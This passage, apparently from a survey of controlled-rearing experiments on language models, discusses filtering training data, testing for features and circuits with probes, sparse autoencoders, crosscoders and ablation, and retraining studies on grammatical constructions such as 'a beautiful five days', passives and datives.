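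The gap is less surprising because most of the pages contained some medical text. About 77% had at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18%, so at least 59% of all pages had some medical content and stayed in the training data. Precision was also poor, since only half the tokens on the flagged pages were medical. The document classifier still had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), because its score counts pages and the token classifier's counts tokens, so an audit should count in the units the network can learn from.

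The figure of 7,000 is a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Computation grows roughly with the square of model size when each model is trained for the ideal length of time, so the six sizes would span a factor of only about 900 in computation. The estimate therefore seems to rely on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest of these models. Prediction error also somewhat overstates how little a network knows, because a network that has never practised producing medical words will give them low probabilities even where it has picked up some of the facts. Rathi and Radford raise this concern about masking, so they also gave their largest models multiple-choice questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their scores in subjects unrelated to medicine did not fall, so the loss of medical knowledge was real and fairly specific. Biology scores fell slightly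 under token filtering. A control run with placeholders over equally long stretches of non-medical text could show whether the gaps themselves caused the drop.

Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered model. Compared with a model from which they had tried to erase medicine after training, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text, the loss-masked model 3 times and the token-removed model 13 times. A network evidently still learns something from masked tokens it reads as context, so a feature that forms despite masking could have come from the masked text. Token removal is therefore better for testing whether a network can do without some content, while masking tests the narrower question of whether it needs practice at predicting that content.

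When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors did progressively less harm. Flipping labels causes both leakage and needless deletions, so this result doesn't measure leakage alone. But we would expect it if the first few leaked examples matter most, and in that case a flat add-back curve would be poor evidence that 200 cases are harmless.

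### A design for one hypothesis

Researchers might test the hypothesis that a language model can learn to prefer "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" to "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" without direct evidence. In this hypothetical case, the corpus has three million sentences, including 10,000 questions like the first, and the filter has the same recall and precision as in the earlier example. Y is the share of such sentence pairs in which the model prefers the grammatical question. To keep all the training sets the same size, the researchers replace the removed sentences with new ones from the same source, which they also filter.

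| Run | Training text | Target questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | The full corpus | 10,000 |
| Altered run | The corpus without the 12,250 sentences that the filter marks | 200 |
| Matched random removal | The corpus without 12,250 other sentences, matched for length and word frequency | 10,000 |
| Add-back runs | The altered text with 200 or 800 of the deleted questions restored | 400 or 1,000 |
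| Broad-filter run, with its own matched removal | The corpus without any question that contains "who", "which" or "that" | Close to 0 |

Each row needs several seeds. Before training, the researchers should also decide how large a drop in Y would count against the hypothesis.

If the altered run scores well above chance and the broad-filter run does about as well, the model has learned the preference from indirect evidence. If the broad-filter run scores much lower, that would suggest the model learned the preference from the 200 leaked questions. But the broad filter also deletes simpler questions such as "Who is happy?", which may be indirect evidence, so the researchers should also test the broad-filtered text with 200 of the target questions put back. If this restores most of the lost accuracy, leakage is the likely explanation.

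## Measuring whether a feature or circuit has formed

The test score in the design above can show whether a model has learned to prefer the grammatical question. To claim that a particular feature or circuit formed, researchers also need evidence from inside the network. They can use four kinds of evidence: behaviour on held-out tests, information that a simple classifier can read from the network's internal activity, parts of the network that respond selectively, and changes in behaviour after disabling a suspected part.

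### Behaviour on held-out tests

A held-out test uses examples that researchers kept out of the training data, so a network can't pass by memorizing them. A good score is still weak evidence about circuits, because different circuits can produce the same answers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits behind variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's answers on another. An average score can therefore reflect several circuits, and altering the training data could remove one without changing the average much.

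Separate training runs can also form different circuits. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review experiments in which random variation between runs produced clusters of networks that generalized differently and had different internal mechanisms. An easy test might not distinguish these clusters. A related dispute concerns shape bias, a behavioural score for how often image networks classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different answer.

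### Information a probe can read

A probe for grammatical number usually has the form

P(plural) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activity values in one layer, w and b are numbers learned from labelled sentences, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The list w is a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe measures how far the activity points that way.

The probe is itself trained, so researchers often train it again on meaningless labels to see how much it can learn on its own. A controlled-rearing experiment also needs the probe's score on an untrained network of the same design. Random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, so this baseline may be well above 50%.

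*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared what probes can read with what the network uses in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. After 1,000 training steps, probes could already read the correct answers to simple tasks from all six model sizes, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC of the largest model's own output started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

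Xun then pushed the activity along the probe's direction. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this changed the answers no more than a push in a random direction did. In four others, it made the answers worse. The test was narrow because it used one direction at one layer, and the best direction for a probe may not be the one the network uses.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives a clearer example of unused information. The models were given text about someone removing an object from a box, and probes could detect the removal from activity at both the object's name and the box's name. When the researchers erased this information at the object's name in early layers, the models answered as if the object were still in the box, but erasing it at the box's name had no such effect.

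### Parts that respond selectively

Researchers can also look for units or directions that respond to one property and little else. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Researchers usually measure them with a prefix-matching score, which is based on where the head attends.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions instead, using a **sparse autoencoder**. This is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activity h from a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero:

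h ≈ Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of z at zero.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) tests whether features that fire more strongly on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones work as error detectors. An error detector should lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences and leave grammatical ones alone. Hardy and Padó therefore disabled the features and required three results: ungrammatical sentences should become more probable, grammatical sentences should hardly change, and the effect should be larger on the ungrammatical sentences. Across 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, the features often met the first criterion, but they met all three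 with statistical significance only once, for one phenomenon in GPT-2.

For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, disabling the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. The features responded selectively to errors, but their effect on the output was almost as large when there was no error.

### Disabling the suspected part

Disabling any large part of a network does damage, so the evidence from disabling a suspected circuit depends on what it is compared with. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared disabling a task's circuit with disabling a random set of parts of the same size and type, and with disabling the circuits for other tasks. When the circuits were built from attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another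 task's circuit, so a coarse circuit can be essential to a task without being specific to it. With circuits built from individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

Disabling a part can also understate its importance, because other parts may make up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute much of this to components they call counterweights, which oppose a signal even in the intact network. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the net change is small.

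They studied models judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect. They then set these neurons to a series of values, from the normal one (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as λ falls. Of 81 later components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues picked components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But when disabling a component has no effect, it is worth trying several strengths and checking whether other components' contributions change.

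Information can also remain in other directions or reappear in later layers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) addresses this by changing the activity at each layer until no linear classifier can detect the property.

### Finding the counterpart in another network

Researchers have to find a circuit's counterpart in an altered run before they can disable it. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so unit 212 in one run has no particular relation to unit 212 in another. Starting both runs from the same weights may help, but training on different data can still give the same unit a different role in each run.

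One solution is to match parts by response. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, gave retrained models the same prompts and compared the attention patterns of their heads:

stability of head h = average over the other runs of [highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer]

One head will always score as the most similar, even if none does the same job, so a similarity score needs a baseline from pairs of reference runs.

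Researchers can also match parts by what they do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways circuits may correspond: in function, position, time of formation, connections to other parts, and geometry. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. A search limited to a head's original layer could therefore miss its counterpart in a retrained model.

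To check a matching method, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) provides some by building networks that solve the same task in different ways. *SharedSAE* (2026) lists other methods, including indices of overall similarity and "stitching" part of one network to another. These can show that two layers carry similar information, but not that a particular feature is present in both.

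### How far dictionaries agree

Matching sparse autoencoder features is difficult even within one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in seed and paired their features. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of the two directions was at least 0.7 (1 means identical). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports the same kind of check for a tiny dictionary.

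| Network | Features in the dictionary | Agreement between seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| GPT-2 | 16,000 | 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |

The matching rules and autoencoder types differ somewhat, so dictionary size may not explain the whole trend. But in every row the underlying network stayed the same. So an altered network may well have a feature from the reference run even if the altered run's dictionary has no match for it.

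Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that reappeared in nearly every dictionary harmed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. Together, the unstable features covered a similar region of activity each time, but the autoencoders divided it up differently, so these features weren't pure noise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests that there may be many equally faithful ways to divide a network into parts. It therefore makes sense to train several autoencoders per network and look for features that nearly all of them recover.

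Comparing directions, as these studies do, works only within one network. Separately trained networks can use different directions for the same feature, so researchers have to compare when the features fire.

### Crosscoders

A **crosscoder** avoids matching two finished dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both networks. It reads the activity of networks A and B on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds both:

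A's activity ≈ W_A f + b_A

B's activity ≈ W_B f + b_B

For each feature, researchers compare the lengths of its columns in the two matrices:

r = ‖W_B‖ / (‖W_A‖ + ‖W_B‖)

A value near 0 suggests that the feature belongs only to A, a value near 1 suggests that it belongs only to B, and a value near 0.5 suggests that A and B share it.

This measure can err in both directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias toward shared features, while *ChronoLens* (2026) warns that column lengths can make a shared feature look specific to one condition. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two networks trained separately from scratch, as in a controlled-rearing experiment. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two networks were nearly unrelated,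 and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overestimated the overlap.

Their remedy was to force some features to have the same direction in both networks. The improved crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared and 4,136 as specific to one network. But we should expect even a shared feature to have unrelated directions in networks from separate runs, so this remedy is better suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. A more direct check would compute a feature from each network's activity separately and test whether it responds to the same text in both.

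A crosscoder also needs a control. *ChronoLens* trains a "null" crosscoder with the same settings and accepts the real one only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null. In a controlled-rearing experiment, the natural null is a crosscoder trained on two reference runs with different seeds.

### How far circuits agree

Researchers often measure the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap can be low even between circuits found in the same network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated a circuit search on resampled sets of examples and got an average overlap of 0.56. In one model, changing the search settings reduced the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.09.

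Some of this instability comes from the search method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.97 between repeated searches with a method designed to be stable, though it was tested on image classification. Stability also depends on the size of the circuit's parts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched a protein model five times. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

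Retraining adds real differences between networks. Bali and colleagues trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 designs. In one eight-layer model, the average stability of attention heads was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The running total to which all the heads add their output was more stable, which may be why the copies behave alike. An overlap of 0.5 between an altered run and a reference run is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two reference runs and between two searches of the same run.

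### Absent, weaker or later

Copies of the model saved throughout training can show whether a missing feature never formed, disappeared or needed more time. A weaker feature starts to strengthen at the usual time but levels off lower, while a delayed feature starts later but eventually reaches the usual level. With a fixed threshold, a weaker feature can be mistaken for a delayed one, because it also takes longer to cross the threshold. Recording when each feature reaches half of its own final strength works better.

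The early part of training needs the most saved copies of the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that a Pythia model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through training. In another model, OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion.

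They also used crosscoders to compare Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One feature, which responds to "man", had 52% of its total effect on agreement across the three checkpoints at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Someone who tested only the 4-billion-token checkpoint would have thought the feature irrelevant.

Ordinary runs also differ in timing. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four seeds went through the same stages at slightly different times. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that 45 training runs developed mostly consistently, with a few outliers. A delay counts as an effect of the data only if it exceeds this variation between runs. The point in training at which runs are compared also matters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions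 of different seeds first converge, then diverge, and then slowly converge again. In small models, the predictions stay apart after diverging.

A flat curve shows only that the feature didn't form within that amount of training. If the step size has shrunk almost to zero by the end, continuing the run will change the network very little, so researchers need a new run with a longer schedule to test whether the feature forms later.

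### One result with several readings

Suppose researchers remove subjects like "a sketch of lights" from the training text. The reference runs pass 90% of the agreement pairs and the altered runs pass 89%. A probe for the subject's number scores 96% on the reference runs, 71% on the altered runs and 65% on an untrained network. Disabling the known agreement circuit lowers the reference runs' score on the pairs by 30 points, while disabling its closest counterpart in the altered runs lowers their score by one point.

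It is tempting to conclude that the altered networks solve the task with a different circuit. The results leave several other readings open:

| Possible reading | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A different circuit does the work | Search the altered networks from scratch, then disable what turns up |
| The old circuit formed, but the researchers matched the wrong parts | Match by function and search all layers |
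| The right part is disabled, but others compensate | Vary the strength and disable the compensating parts too |
| The number feature is in another layer or in a form the probe can't read | Train new probes at every layer and word position, including nonlinear ones |
| The test can be passed without tracking the subject's number | Use new nouns, longer phrases and misleading neighbouring words |
| The old circuit is still forming while a simpler one handles the test | Measure saved copies and train for longer |
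| Reference runs differ from one another just as much | Make the same comparisons between reference runs |

Several of these could be true at once. Researchers have strong evidence for a different circuit only when they find one whose removal lowers the altered networks' accuracy far more than removing a random set of components of the same size, and when this result holds across seeds.

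## Removing a grammatical construction from the training text

Most controlled-rearing experiments on language models measure only behaviour. Patil and colleagues ran fifteen such experiments on the same corpus, using a method they call Filtered Corpus Training. In one of them, they deleted subjects like "a sketch of lights".

### Fifteen filters on one corpus

The corpus was 83 million tokens of English Wikipedia. A parser labelled each word with its part of speech and linked it to the word it depends on. Each filter searched for a pattern in these links. The filter for phrases like "a sketch of lights" searched for a chain of links from a verb to its subject noun, then to another noun, then to a preposition.

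Some of the filters remove a construction completely, while others remove it only where it occurs with words from the test. With the narrower filters, the model needs to generalize less to pass the test, since it only has to extend a familiar construction to more words.

Patil and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs with 68.0 million weights and eight-layer Transformers with 67.1 million, and tested both on BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A **minimal pair** is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one detail. BLiMP has 67 tests of 1,000 pairs each, and the fifteen filters target 31 of them. The table gives accuracy before and after filtering for five of the 31, averaged over five seeds. The ungrammatical alternative follows the slash.

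| Test pair | Sentences deleted | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 18.5% | 81.3 → 58.1 | 82.1 → 74.2 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 0.09% | 98.4 → 91.5 | 92.4 → 63.1 |
| There aren't many / all lights darkening | 1.15% | 96.5 → 80.1 | 95.3 → 83.2 |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 2.67% | 68.4 → 60.7 | 70.1 → 61.6 |
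| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 1.54% | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 99.2 |

The effect depends little on how much text a filter deletes. "Ever" normally needs a word like "not" or "only" before it. Fewer than 3,000 sentences in the corpus had a word like "ever" after "only", and deleting them lowered the Transformers' scores by 29 points.

Accuracy can also hide an effect. In the last row, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to less than 5 for both architectures. The original margin was so wide that the models could lose almost half of it and still get nearly every pair right.

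The opposite problem affects tests that the models fail even before the corpus is filtered. Given "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join", Transformers trained on the full corpus choose correctly only 37% of the time, and LSTMs 27%, perhaps because an encyclopedia contains so few questions. If accuracy on such a test barely changes after filtering, that isn't evidence of generalization.

Across all the targeted tests, filtering lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points for Transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. Patil and colleagues conclude that both architectures can generalize from indirect evidence. It isn't always obvious what that evidence was. After one filter removed phrases like "at least five" and "at most six" from object position, Transformers still scored 80% on one of the two matching tests, down from 86%. Patil and colleagues could not say which remaining sentences had helped.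 *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* has since used influence functions to investigate that question.

### Better prediction without better generalization

The Transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, with an average perplexity of 47.1 on unseen Wikipedia text, against 53.6 (lower is better). But when a construction was missing from the training text, the two architectures' average losses, 4.6 and 5.4 points, did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). If the Transformers predicted text better because they had learned grammar better, we would expect them to lose less.

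This is limited evidence. With only fifteen filters and such varied results, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the LSTMs to about 4 in favour of the Transformers. The average also combines large differences in opposite directions, since LSTMs lost far more on "a sketch of lights" and Transformers lost far more on "only Bill would ever complain". The experiment shows that perplexity is a poor guide to which architecture will be less affected by a particular deletion. It doesn't show that the two generalize equally well, and a comparison of two architectures can't establish much about how prediction relates to generalization overall.

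### Learning "a beautiful five days" from its relatives

"A beautiful five days" is an odd phrase, because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and adjectives normally follow numbers. Phrases of this type are also rare. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 of them in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances.

Their test is harder than a minimal pair. A model has to prefer "a beautiful five days" to each of four corrupted versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed one time in sixteen, or 6.25%. Some of these versions contain fewer or more common words, so Misra and Mahowald used a score that corrects for both:

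score(C) = (1 / |C|) × log [ P_model(C | preceding words) / P_frequency(C) ]

C is the phrase, |C| is its length in tokens, and P_frequency is the probability the phrase would have if each word occurred independently at its usual rate. The score is high when a model assigns the phrase a higher probability than P_frequency.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none, so the result can't come from memorized word sequences of that length. The models trained without the construction also matched some finer human preferences, such as people's dislike of "a blue five pencils".

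Misra and Mahowald used scrambled phrases to check whether the rest of English helps models learn the normal one. They took the models described earlier, which had trained on "five beautiful a days" in place of the normal phrase, and tested them on the scrambled phrase against four corruptions of it. These models passed only 37% of the tests, although they had trained on more than 2,000 examples of the scrambled phrase. Models trained without any examples of the normal phrase did better when tested on it. The two sets of tests may differ in difficulty, but we would expect this result if other English phrases help models learn the normal order but not the scrambled one.

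To find out which phrases help, Misra and Mahowald deleted several candidates along with the phrase itself:

- Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which differ only in the first word, had almost no effect.
- Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", had a large effect.
- Making numerals as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" also had a large effect.

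These results are scores rather than accuracy. Removing related phrases such as singular amounts made the unseen phrase 36.5% less likely on average, and removing as much unrelated text had much less effect. The evidence from singular amounts is more interesting than the evidence from balancing numerals and adjectives. Balancing also lowered the scores of models that count word sequences, so its effect may reflect which words usually follow "a". Removing singular amounts had little effect on the counting models, which suggests that the neural networks had learned something more abstract, perhaps that English can treat "five days" as one unit.

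These related phrases mattered much less when "a beautiful five days" stayed in the training text. The advantage of more varied examples described earlier held for the adjectives and nouns in the phrase, but more varied numbers made little difference.

### Verbs that resist the passive

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Children are rarely told that such passives are wrong, and they can't just reject every passive they haven't heard, because English speakers accept some that few people have heard, such as "The editor was defenestrated by the writer".

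Linguists have proposed two kinds of indirect evidence a learner could use. According to the **entrenchment** hypothesis, someone who often hears a verb in the active and never in the passive eventually concludes that the passive is wrong for that verb. According to the **affectedness** hypothesis, the passive suits verbs that describe something being changed or moved. Dropping a cup affects the cup, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour.

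Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found that the language model GPT-2 judged such passives much as people do, and that verbs seldom used in the passive tended to be less acceptable there. This correlation can't separate the hypotheses, because verbs with low affectedness are also rare in the passive. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, therefore trained models from scratch on 100 million words of web text and on altered versions of it, with five seeds for each. They measured

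passive drop = log P(active sentence) − log P(passive sentence)

A large drop means that the verb works poorly in the passive. Across 28 verbs, the drops for models trained on the original text correlated at 0.9 with the drops in people's ratings.

To test entrenchment, they removed sentences from the training text so that ordinary verbs had the same ratio of active to passive sentences as verbs that resist the passive. "Drop" occurred in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, while "last" occurred in 723 active and only four passive ones. They kept 3,253 of the active sentences with "drop" and 18 of the passive ones, which matched the ratio for "last". They did this for twelve pairs of verbs, and the altered verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points every time. In nearly every case it stayed well below the resistant verb's, so frequency explains only part of the resistance.

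This manipulation mostly removed direct evidence that "drop" has a passive, since the number of active sentences hardly changed. The result therefore shows that passive examples help, but the entrenchment hypothesis also holds that active examples count against the passive. Leong and Linzen tested that part by adding an invented verb to between 0 and 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb occurred, the larger its passive drop became.

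But the sentences with the invented verb became more probable overall as the models trained on more examples of it. The gap apparently grew because active sentences gained more probability than passive ones, not because the passives became less probable. Wang and colleagues warn that measures that subtract one sentence's score from another's have this problem. In their work on "she laughed me", they use only the probability of the ungrammatical sentence.

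To test affectedness, Leong and Linzen put verbs that resist the passive into sentences that had contained ordinary verbs. In one, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They replaced 30% or 70% of a verb's active transitive sentences with these altered ones, keeping the total the same. The average passive drop fell by 1.25 points in the 30% condition and 2.53 in the 70% condition, compared with less than 0.2 for other verbs. "Cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable in the passive, but "last" didn't change consistently. Most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", so even the 70% condition altered only 9% of its occurrences.

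Models trained on the invented verb in high-affectedness sentences, such as ones about robbing a shop, had a slightly larger passive drop than models trained on it in low-affectedness sentences. This is the opposite of what the affectedness hypothesis predicts, though Leong and Linzen count it as support. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and each group of models was tested on sentences of its own type, so the test sentences may have caused it. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes only from the replaced verbs.

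Wang and colleagues tested for **preemption**, the idea that a competing expression is stronger evidence against a construction than other uses of the verb are. They trained models on 26 million words of conversation with children and studied six verbs, with five seeds per condition. Removing "she made me laugh" sentences for one verb made "she laughed me" less probable, the reverse of what preemption predicts. Removing such sentences for all verbs at once produced a weak preemption effect. One explanation is that models learn from pairs like "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil" that the two patterns go together. "She made me laugh" would then support "she laughed me" as long as other verbs still show the connection.

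*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports causal evidence for preemption, but this evidence comes from training existing models further. The paper acknowledges that adding examples of the usual form may only have strengthened a pattern that was already dominant.

### Word order after "give"

English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", a choice known as the dative alternation, and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn this tendency from dative sentences themselves or from English as a whole, where short phrases also tend to come first.

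The researchers trained models with about 125 million weights on 88 million words, using three random seeds for each version of the text. In some versions, they changed only the datives. In others, they removed the datives and all similar sentences, then reordered the phrases in every remaining sentence by length. The table shows how strongly phrase length affected the models' choices. More negative numbers mean a stronger preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

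| Training text | Effect of length |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.174 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.081 |
| No datives | −0.048 |
| No datives or similar sentences | −0.056 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | −0.012 (not significant) |
| No datives or similar sentences, short phrases first | −0.064 |
| The same, random order | −0.017 (not significant) |
| The same, long phrases first | 0.010 (not significant) |
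| The same, long phrases first and the main word of each phrase last | 0.055 |

Removing the datives eliminated more than two thirds of the effect, so most of it came from direct evidence. The rest evidently depended on word order elsewhere, because it disappeared when the other sentences had random order and reversed in the last version. Models trained with long phrases first predicted their own kind of text better than models trained on random order did, yet had less preference for short phrases first. This is evidence against the explanation that models trained on reordered text simply learned less because the text is strange.

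The effect was larger when every dative appeared in both orders than when the training text had no datives. This is puzzling, because balanced datives don't favor putting the short phrase first. A model may need some experience with datives before it can apply a general preference to them. With only three seeds, the difference could also be due to chance.

Leftover datives may be a bigger problem than Yao and colleagues allow for. They checked 4,000 of the remaining utterances by hand, found one dative, and estimated that about 2,250 were left in the corpus. To offset these, they added the same number of datives in the opposite order to the versions with no datives or balanced ones. They call 2,250 a conservative upper bound, but finding one in a sample of 4,000 is compatible with more than 12,000 in the whole corpus. The reordered versions are less vulnerable because any leftover datives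 would have been reordered too.

Whether a recipient was alive had no reliable effect on the choice overall, even in models trained on the original text. It did affect the choice for individual verbs, and these effects were similar in models trained on text without the datives.

### Invented words and other failures

The results so far suggest that language models make good use of indirect evidence, but Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences containing invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text, rather than removing sentences, and trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on the result. Because the invented words occurred nowhere else, they knew exactly how much evidence the model had about each one.

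Suppose that the test is whether a model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Oba and colleagues compared three kinds of training sentence:

- Direct evidence was the correct test sentence itself.
- Lexically indirect evidence had the same structure but different words, as in "wug is painting herself".
- Syntactically indirect evidence had a different structure, as in "wug judges her work".

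"Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?" tested seven grammatical phenomena by adding up to 100 sentences containing an invented word to the training text. When the added sentences were identical to the test sentence, accuracy generally improved, though more slowly for some phenomena than others. Sentences with the same structure but different surrounding words helped with only about half of the phenomena, including agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. Sentences that also differed in structure mostly didn't help.

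In one experiment, Oba and colleagues tried to teach the model that an invented verb takes an object by training it on clauses like "what no prey can wug", where "what" is the object. The more of these clauses the model trained on, the worse it did on sentences like "some trees wugged the car". It had apparently learned from the clauses' word order that nothing follows the verb, rather than learning from their structure that the verb takes an object.

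These results contradict the filtering experiments less directly than they seem to. After filtering, a model has to use an unfamiliar construction, but with words it has trained on in many other sentences. Oba and colleagues' model had to learn a new word's properties from at most 100 sentences, and it trained on about a fifth as much text as Patil and colleagues' models.

The form of the invented words also made the task harder. Each was an artificial symbol with no recognizable parts, and plurals had no "-s". When Oba and colleagues instead used pronounceable words with normal endings, accuracy on three kinds of agreement was between 81% and 91% without any added examples, compared with 47% to 62% for the symbols. Ordinary spelling evidently helps models a lot with new words. The experiment still shows that a small model can fail to draw an inference that seems easy to people, even after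 dozens of examples.

Models also fail on some constructions made of ordinary words. English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", because a question word can't refer to something inside a phrase like "after seeing". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* describes work by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn this restriction when tested strictly. The paper's own models did better, scoring above chance on four classic problems from research on child language after training on 10 million words. Filtering the direct evidence out of the training text had no consistent effect. But the models improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew.

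A model can also learn the form of a construction without its meaning. In "She can't walk, let alone run", running has to be harder than walking. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words or less generalized to the form of this phrase, in experiments that included five filtered versions of the training text. On a test of its meaning, the unfiltered models scored 4.9%. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94%, but it answered written questions, while the small models were judged by the probabilities they gave to sentences. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) concluded that language models can learn both the form and the meaning of such phrases, so the failure may be specific to small models or to the earlier test.

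Misra and Mahowald tested whether models accept the phrase "a beautiful five days", but not whether they can interpret it.

### Evidence from inside the networks

All the retraining results in this section are based on the probabilities that models assigned to sentences. Patil and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald, Leong and Linzen, Yao and colleagues, and Oba and colleagues did not probe their models' internal activity or disable any part of the models. Their experiments therefore show which behaviour survives a change to the training text, but not which features or circuits produce it.

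A good score after filtering can have several internal explanations, as the worked example on agreement showed. A large drop, such as the 29 points on "only Bill would ever complain", is just as ambiguous. The models may have no feature linking "only" to "ever", or they may have one that affects the output too weakly to decide most pairs.

Patil and colleagues cite an earlier study that did examine models' internal activity. In it, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on filtered text to study words like "ever" and "any". These words tend to occur where a general statement implies a more specific one. For example, "Nobody owns a dog" implies "Nobody owns a poodle", and English speakers also accept "Nobody owns any dogs". Probes could identify these contexts from the models' internal activity, and the models' judgments about the contexts closely matched their judgments about where "any"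 and "ever" can go. One feature could plausibly underlie both kinds of judgment. To confirm this, researchers would need to disable the feature in models trained with and without the deleted sentences, and check whether the preference for "ever" in the right places disappears in both groups.

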